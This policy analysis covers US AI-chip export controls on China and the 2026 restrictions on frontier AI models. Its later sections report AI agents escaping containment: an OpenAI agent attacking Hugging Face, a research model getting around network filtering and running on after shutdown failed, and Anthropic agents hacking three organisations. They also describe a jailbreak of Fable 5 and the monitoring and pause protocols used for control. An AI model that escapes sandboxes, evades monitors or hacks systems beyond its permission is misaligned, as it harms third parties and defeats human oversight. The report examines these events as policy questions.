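In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In return, Nvidia would pay the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The legal basis for such payments is doubtful, since the Constitution forbids export taxes and a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences. Taking a share of each sale also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, whatever the security risk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*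 reported that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a rule in January. Officials now review applications for H200-class chips case by case. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared and that fall below a fixed performance ceiling. As American chips improve, the rule will therefore become stricter relative to them, unless officials raise the ceiling.

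Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips for any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling. Data centres that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

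The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

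| Date | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on A100-class chips and advanced equipment | Fear of military and surveillance use |
| October 2023 | Stricter thresholds | Nvidia chips designed to fall just below the old ones |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | DeepSeek's success |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the diffusion rule | Protests from industry and partner governments |
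| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed | A deal for 15% of the proceeds, during trade talks |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Payment, and fear of competition from Huawei |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access | Chinese firms renting chips abroad |

None of these rules appears to have had a sunset clause or an exit condition. The law behind them requires officials to keep evaluating how the controls affect American technological leadership, but it does not specify what finding should end them. The government eased controls because of lobbying, trade bargaining and worries about market share, and it never first concluded that the military danger had passed.

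### Protection that another government provides

DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. If both chips cost $20,000, a Chinese buyer would pay about 67% more for the same amount of work on the Huawei chip, and China would need a tariff of that size on the Nvidia chip to make the two equally attractive. An export ban also steers buyers to the Huawei chip, however large the gap in quality. As in Brazil's reserved computer market, domestic users bear the cost, in this case Chinese AI developers. China collects no tariff revenue, but it doesn't have to defend an import barrier under trade rules.

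The models of infant-industry protection assume that the government that grants the protection can also remove it. Here the United States provided the protection and China could continue it. (A domestic cap on compute could protect foreign developers in a similar way if it did not bind them.)

Melitz's test suggests a further effect, although none of the studies of chip controls applies the test. Once Nvidia's chips could disappear from the Chinese market at any time, a domestic supplier also became insurance against losing them. This raised the yearly benefit that Melitz weighs against the fixed learning cost, so a project that was too expensive in 2021 might have been worthwhile in 2023.

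The limits on equipment and memory have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to learn, much as the duty on iron held back American tinplate makers. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, therefore opposes broad bans on chip sales but supports the limits on chipmaking equipment. But those limits also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The toolmakers may take longer than the chipmakers to use it, since the most advanced lithography machines are harder to copy than most chips.

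### Chinese chips in 2026

Nvidia had about 95% of China's market before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By the first half of 2026, it had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) puts Chinese makers' combined share above half. In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

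Brookings puts the American share at "exactly zero", which conflicts with IDC's count but may be close to the truth for new, officially approved sales. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). IDC may have counted chips that arrived by other routes.

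A large share of a closed market is weak evidence of quality, as Brazil's computer makers showed. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, instead compares total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by their performance. McGuire wrote that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's own plans included no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. In McGuire's middle forecast, China makes a million AI chips in 2026, and Huawei's total computing power falls from under 3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 1% in 2027.

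Chinese makers seem to have beaten that forecast for volume. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 1.016 million AI accelerators other than GPUs (the type Nvidia sells) in China in the first half of 2026 alone, and that Chinese companies dominated that group. Many of these may be much weaker than Huawei's best chips. Even in McGuire's high forecast, with two million chips in 2026, Huawei produces only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts the share even lower, with 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips providing under 1% of American competitors' capacity. Meanwhile, Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, whereas McGuire had assumed that its chip output would grow by half.

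Some of the "Chinese" output was also not made in China. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, produced nearly three million Ascend dies (the silicon pieces inside a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Memory is another bottleneck. By one estimate, Huawei had enough dies for up to 1.5 million chips in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000. An industry that depends on old stocks of foreign parts has not yet passed the Mill test, even if its sales are high.

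Other companies show signs of progress. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of a chip said to match the H20, and at least nine Chinese makers have each passed 10,000 shipments or orders. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. Huawei says that a new design that stacks chips will match TSMC's future 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031 without the best lithography machines, but nobody outside the company can check this yet.

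### Beijing's own limits on foreign chips

By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to Chinese companies. The US government had approved ten buyers, but Chinese officials would not allow the purchases. They had already discouraged the H20 and another Nvidia chip, citing security, and had told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

Beijing refused the H20, and then refused a better chip, the H200, when it was offered. The second refusal counts against McGuire's view, plausible in December 2025, that the first was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Brookings attributes the refusal of the H200 to a lack of trust. American officials had allowed the H20, restricted it and allowed it again within months, so any Chinese company that built its systems around the H200 would risk losing its supplier. Lifting the restriction did not restore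 the market because the American promise to keep selling was not credible, which is an unusual form of time inconsistency.

The H200 plan gave Beijing another reason to refuse, because Brookings says it was meant to keep Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia so that they would not develop rival chips. Software makes this dependence hard to end. Each developer that adapts its programs to Huawei's chips makes those chips more useful to the next developer, which is the kind of spillover the Kemp test requires. Large purchases of H200s would interrupt that process, so the Chinese government has a reason to protect the industry even where individual companies would rather buy American chips.

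China has followed this pattern before. In the early 2000s it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while a local network, UnionPay, developed. It lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012, but Mastercard did not get an operating licence until 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024. By the time protection began to end, UnionPay could match the foreign networks and no longer had much need of it. China might likewise open its chip market to foreign firms only once its own chipmakers can match them.

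### Smuggled and rented chips

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that together they would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. Estimates of Huawei's total output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* quotes a 2024 New York Times report on a market in Shenzhen where vendors described sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips.

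Smuggling weakens both the export controls and the protection they give Chinese chipmakers, because a company that can get an Nvidia chip illegally has less reason to buy Huawei's. But buyers cannot rely on smugglers for steady supply or repairs, so large companies still need a legal alternative. One analyst, Sanders, told The Cipher Brief that technology to verify a chip's location could make smuggling negligible, and that the controls work even with current levels of smuggling.

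### Whether the controls built a rival

The argument that export controls helped Chinese chipmakers starts with the poor results of earlier Chinese policy. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that China has put $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014. The goal was for Chinese firms to supply 70% of domestic demand by 2025, but they supplied about 30% because Chinese customers preferred better foreign products. Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, but their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. On this reading, public money had created supply, but demand came only when customers feared being cut off from foreign suppliers. Tech Policy Press reports that Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy helped. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen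 Huang, makes a similar argument, though Nvidia would profit from looser controls.

On the other reading, China would have built up its own chip industry even without the controls. Its 2014 plan already aimed for a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy restricts foreign firms' access as domestic firms become more capable. The UnionPay case fits that pattern, and no American export ban prompted it. If so, the effect of the controls was to limit how much computing power China had in the meantime. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

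Both accounts could be largely right, because the controls may have deprived China of years of compute and also created a stronger competitor. For the United States this reverses the usual Bastable calculation, since the gains come early and the losses come later. Suppose the United States gains 100 a year from the controls for four years, then loses 40 a year to a stronger Chinese industry. Without discounting, the losses would cancel the gains by the end of year fourteen. Anyone who expects the most important AI systems to arrive within the first four years will give those later losses much less weight. Brookings cites a similar judgement by the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who thought the diffusion rule made most sense if transformative AI was three to five years away.

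Researchers could narrow the dispute over causes by comparing Chinese products that the controls covered with similar ones that they did not, as Lane did for South Korea's targeted industries. The existing figures do not fit the first reading well, because the switch to domestic suppliers is most visible in older types of chip. The controls mostly did not cover these, and Chinese capacity for them had been growing quickly since 2014. Fear of future controls could still explain part of the switch. Companies' purchasing records would help if they showed whether managers changed suppliers after American announcements or after orders from Beijing.

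Sales outside China would be a better test of Chinese chips, as exports were for Korean steel, if buyers could also freely import Nvidia's. Subsidised exports would be weaker evidence, so a researcher would also need to know Huawei's costs. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI chip cluster that a Chinese company owned and operated abroad.

Any estimate of the compute that China lost would have to count smuggled and rented chips as well as legal ones. The November 2026 rule may make this easier by removing much of the rented supply. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models abroad. If their models then fall further behind during 2027, domestic chips were not yet an adequate substitute. If the lag stays about the same, either Chinese chipmakers or smugglers have filled the gap, and only a count of the chips would show which.

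## Temporary restrictions imposed on frontier models in 2026

The American chip controls have lasted more than four years. In June 2026 the US government used the same branch of law to restrict two finished AI models, then lifted the restriction after 18 days. OpenAI also halted parts of its own training twice that year, for two weeks in the summer and again in late September. These short episodes resemble the temporary limits that the infant-industry argument might support, because safeguards were supposed to improve before each one ended.

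### The export controls on Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending software against attack.

On the afternoon of June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security authorities but gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is presumably why the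 order could cover a French engineer in California. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on frontier models.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already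 get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government did not publish a competing analysis.

Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards. The order originated outside that testing. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that another company took the jailbreak to administration officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton also notes that nobody had determined that Fable 5 was riskier than other models.

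### How the controls ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The Commerce Department ended its licence requirement once the company had accepted such commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

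The government had not announced an exit condition. Officials told Anthropic privately that they would lift the restrictions once the company addressed their security concerns, according to unnamed people quoted by Fortune (2026). Because the order had not explained those concerns, outsiders could not judge how close Anthropic was to addressing them.

Officials also gave little explanation when the restrictions ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sexton complains that the administration did not explain its decision or say what had made the model safe. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, similarly describes controls that the department "never explained".

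Anthropic published its own list of changes, but only the government knows which one persuaded it. The list includes a classifier that directly addresses Amazon's report and a promise of computing power for government research, which does not make Fable 5 any harder to misuse. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the tests do not explain why the model had to be withdrawn.

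The controls may therefore have ended as much through bargaining as through a technical finding, as the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip did in 2025. Anthropic had reason to settle because it had recently filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the administration could have hindered (Fortune, 2026). The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* accused the government of improvising rules and politicians of "horse-trading with AI companies".

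Sexton also suspects unequal treatment, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was under no such order. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The Economist thought this request eased fears that officials were pursuing a grudge against Anthropic.

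Lutnick warned in his letter that the department could reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic missed its commitments, according to the news site Noqta. Unlike WTO safeguards, these controls have no minimum wait before they can be reimposed, so Anthropic's customers have to allow for the possibility that a model will suddenly become unavailable.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to decide when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use a threshold on this scale as an exit condition, lifting a restriction when the score fell below it. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which could face restrictions based on it. That makes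 the scale vulnerable to capture unless somebody else sets the threshold.

### OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI imposed its restrictions on itself. Earlier in the summer, it had paused its staff's access to a model designed for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It used those failures to build new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

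A larger pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacker was an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. OpenAI disclosed on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, often while it uses tools and runs code.

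OpenAI used the time to isolate risky training jobs from the internet and from one another, and to monitor more of them. The new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

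Some of OpenAI's resources moved into safety work. The company prioritized safety and alignment jobs when it moved work into the more secure environments. But the same security rules delayed research of every kind, and many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety rules, an internal group recommends safeguards, senior leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. While making these judgments, the company was also rewriting the rules because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

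Days earlier, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies could end up on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. A company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost, while any safety lessons it publishes also help its competitors.

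### The second pause, in late September

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, a research model got past them. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

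This was an early trial of the August improvements, with mixed results. Detection was fast, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but fast detection is of limited use if the job keeps running. The first pause had ended before OpenAI had a reliable way to stop a model that escaped.

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The suspension lasted until October 1, and the public could use ChatGPT throughout. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI also gave a more specific condition for resuming: it had to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial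 testing, in which testers try to break the safeguards.

To close the gap, OpenAI added blocks to two independent layers of its defences, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the model, even though that run already penalised such escapes, and planned a new one with more alignment work. Fixing only the network would have left a model that still tended to look for gaps.

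On September 28, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, so it was not yet a requirement for the resumed training.

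The same day, OpenAI delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards more fully on November 18. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway. A halt order cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures directly address the failure of September 20, but the description dates from seven weeks after training resumed, and some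 of the measures may have been introduced after October 1.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic preferred ongoing checks to a halt. In November, its chief executive reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Anthropic had committed to this earlier in the autumn without waiting for a law or for its competitors. Amodei called these actions "first steps" towards following the federal rules proposed in the same essay, and hoped to formalise them over time.

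Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but Anthropic seems to have stopped some work. Its agents had escaped from test environments and hacked three organisations. In response, according to 北京商报, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper gives no start or end date for the freeze.

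Embedded evaluators could give an outsider a view of the evidence before a decision, which OpenAI's pauses lacked. But an evaluator who thinks a training run should stop still depends on the company to stop it, unless the company has given up that decision. Anthropic can also abandon what it adopted voluntarily.

### How the endings compare

| | Stated end date | Stated exit condition | Outside judge | Published reason for ending |
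|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 controls, June 12–30 | None | None in public | Commerce Department, with tests by CAISI | Brief official statement; Anthropic listed its changes |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, disclosed August 18 | None | None before the disclosure | None; OpenAI decided | OpenAI listed its new safeguards |
| OpenAI's second pause, announced September 25, ended October 1 | None | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing | None; OpenAI decided | OpenAI described its safeguards in November |
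| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None | None | Evaluators have access, but the commitment is voluntary | Still in force |

None of the restrictions had a sunset clause, and only the September pause had a specific public exit condition while it was in force. The government was independent of Anthropic but revealed less of its reasoning than OpenAI did. OpenAI published more about its safeguards but could decide on its own whether they were sufficient. The biologists at Asilomar also judged their own progress, but they came from many institutions.

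The completed restrictions all ended within weeks, too soon to test the warning that temporary measures tend to become permanent. The lobby in Xu's model takes years to gain strength, and nobody could build a business that depended on Fable 5 being unavailable for 18 days. The pauses also didn't test whether a developer would keep an expensive restriction, since two weeks is only about 4% of a year's training time.

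Some of the pressures against a longer limit were already visible. President Trump said during the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it wanted to keep its lead over China. According to TechSpot, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slower pace helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A court may see an agreement among competitors to slow down for safety as an agreement to restrict supply.

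OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two-week pause ended. The company wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Keeping that run on hold for a year while a rival completed a similar one would show much more about OpenAI's willingness to wait than either pause did.

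## Proposals to slow frontier AI and how each would end

The 2026 restrictions on frontier models that have ended lasted only weeks. Politicians, companies and advocacy groups have now proposed limits that could last for years. Most aim at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. Many focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little human input.

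In an earlier, simpler proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter in March 2023 to ask AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter set no maximum length, and no leading lab paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the idea "made little sense" at the time, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of capable models from the weak ones they had. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent that time on alignment. Amodei does not mention infant industries, but the reasoning is similar, since a delay is justified only if safety capacity can grow during it.

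Amodei followed this essay with an outline of federal legislation in November 2026. OpenAI's leaders suggested limits that AI labs would agree on among themselves. In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna and Senator Bernie Sanders want bans, one conditional and one permanent. A California bill would let state officials adjust limits every quarter. AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes another plan in *How to pace the US frontier*, and ARI proposes one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

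| Proposal | What it limits | How long | Exit condition | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait (Anthropic's chief executive) | Use of a much stronger model to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first | None except time | An agency, which could lengthen the wait | Each wait expires, and the next model starts another |
| Khanna's bill | Recursive self-improvement | No fixed date | Federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | A new federal agency | Ban continues |
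| California bill | Share of compute for self-improvement, and internal use of new models | No fixed date | None, but officials review the limits quarterly | State emergency services office | Existing limits presumably stay |
| Compute minimums (AI forecasters) | Compute available for improving capabilities | No fixed date | None, but measured capabilities guide the percentages | US government, with outside auditors | Minimums stay |
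| Nine-year framework (advocacy group) | Development and use that fall short of federal standards | Nine years | None except time | Congress | Whole regime lapses |
| OpenAI's capability limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | No fixed date | Adequate safeguards at each limit | AI labs, by agreement | AI stays below the current limit |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence | Permanent | None | Congress, by repeal | Ban continues |

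### A wait before each new model helps build the next

Amodei's outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limit is the most specific. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the key passage, which proposes that developers wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. A ban on all AI assistance would stop much harmless work, such as writing code that filters data, which companies have used AI models to do for years.

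Each wait would end automatically, but the rule would apply again to the next model, so the law could be permanent even though every restriction under it was short. An infant-industry tariff, by contrast, is supposed to end once, for the whole industry.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then.

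In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Even the longer delay is well short of the one or two years Amodei hopes for.

The delay is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and makes research 20% faster than the model before it. In 60 days with the old model, a lab does work that would take 50 days with the new one, so it loses only 10 days per generation.

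Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, made a simpler calculation about Anthropic's 14 days. Under the generous assumptions that all progress stops during each wait and that six more generations separate today's models from ones nobody can stop, the waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly.

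Amodei answers that even a short delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. Testers get a chance to find problems before the model can influence the next one, a benefit that a forecast of when superintelligence arrives does not measure. The size of that benefit depends on what testers can find in 14 or 90 days.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the example above, researchers would always be three generations behind and would work at about 58% of the speed that the newest model allows. The public would probably also have access to each model before its developer could use it for research. The rule would have little effect if recursive self-improvement turned out to be slow, so sceptics have less reason to oppose it.

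Auditors could easily count the days since a model finished training, but they would have a harder time deciding which uses of the model count as AI research. In both versions, the restriction on a model would expire even if testers did not yet understand the model, unless officials stepped in. Amodei would give an agency the power to step in, which brings back the political decision that an automatic wait avoids.

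### Bans that wait for an agency

*'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill to prohibit recursive self-improvement. The bill would also prohibit models from changing, on their own, their basic goals or the systems that contain them and shut them down. Both prohibitions would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency, created by the bill, had approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models.

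The government would therefore have to hire staff and write rules before any developer could meet the condition. California's reactor builders and American virologists have waited a long time for the federal government to meet similar conditions. Khanna's ban could at least end piece by piece, since the agency could approve one activity and refuse another. But officials might still be slow to approve anything, because they would get the blame for allowing a dangerous project, while few people would notice the harm from an approval that came two years late.

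California state senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The bill is part of a package covered in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban has no deadline for Congress to postpone and no exit condition for anyone to obstruct. A later Congress could still repeal it, as Congress replaced the tinplate condition in 1894, but deadlock would favour the ban's supporters by leaving it in force. The hardest part would probably be defining superintelligence, since regulators would have to decide where it begins before anyone had built it.

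### Limits that officials keep adjusting

California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, 2026, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest. They would have to publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety and for capabilities, which independent evaluators would verify. The bill would also cap the share of compute that a lab can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make labs wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

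Another account, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a different default, in which the office could set limits only after a finding that AI progress was accelerating dangerously. A slow or unwilling office would then mean no cap at all, whereas developers would have to persuade officials to loosen a cap that applied from the start.

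The bill appears to have no sunset clause. Quarterly reviews would mean forty decisions in ten years, and lobbyists could try to influence each one. But none would be very large, and officials could correct a mistake within months. The proposal has support from Governor Gavin Newsom, who recommended in November that the state get the power to cap recursive self-improvement, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

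The AI Futures Project would set minimums for how companies use their compute instead of a cap. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The government would measure frontier capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow. Raising the minimum for outside customers to 100% would amount to a pause.

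These minimums would move chips into safety work directly, which a simple limit on frontier development might not do. Companies could still pass off capability research as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would make them publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that cheated would then be paying for research its competitors could copy. The safety minimum would start at perhaps 5% and rise once the safety compute was producing useful safety research without advancing capabilities too much. Publication would also spread knowledge between firms, as the Kemp test requires.

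The group admits that fixed percentages provide most of their extra time too early, while AI is relatively weak. Researchers could learn more from a later slowdown, when they have stronger models to study and help them. The group would therefore prefer to limit risk directly, if regulators could do so competently. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. In the group's example, the government would allow about 1% a month on average.

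Three companies at that level for a year and a half would together have roughly a 40% chance of causing a takeover. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense, and presents it as what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The group would lower the threshold if China adopted similar rules.

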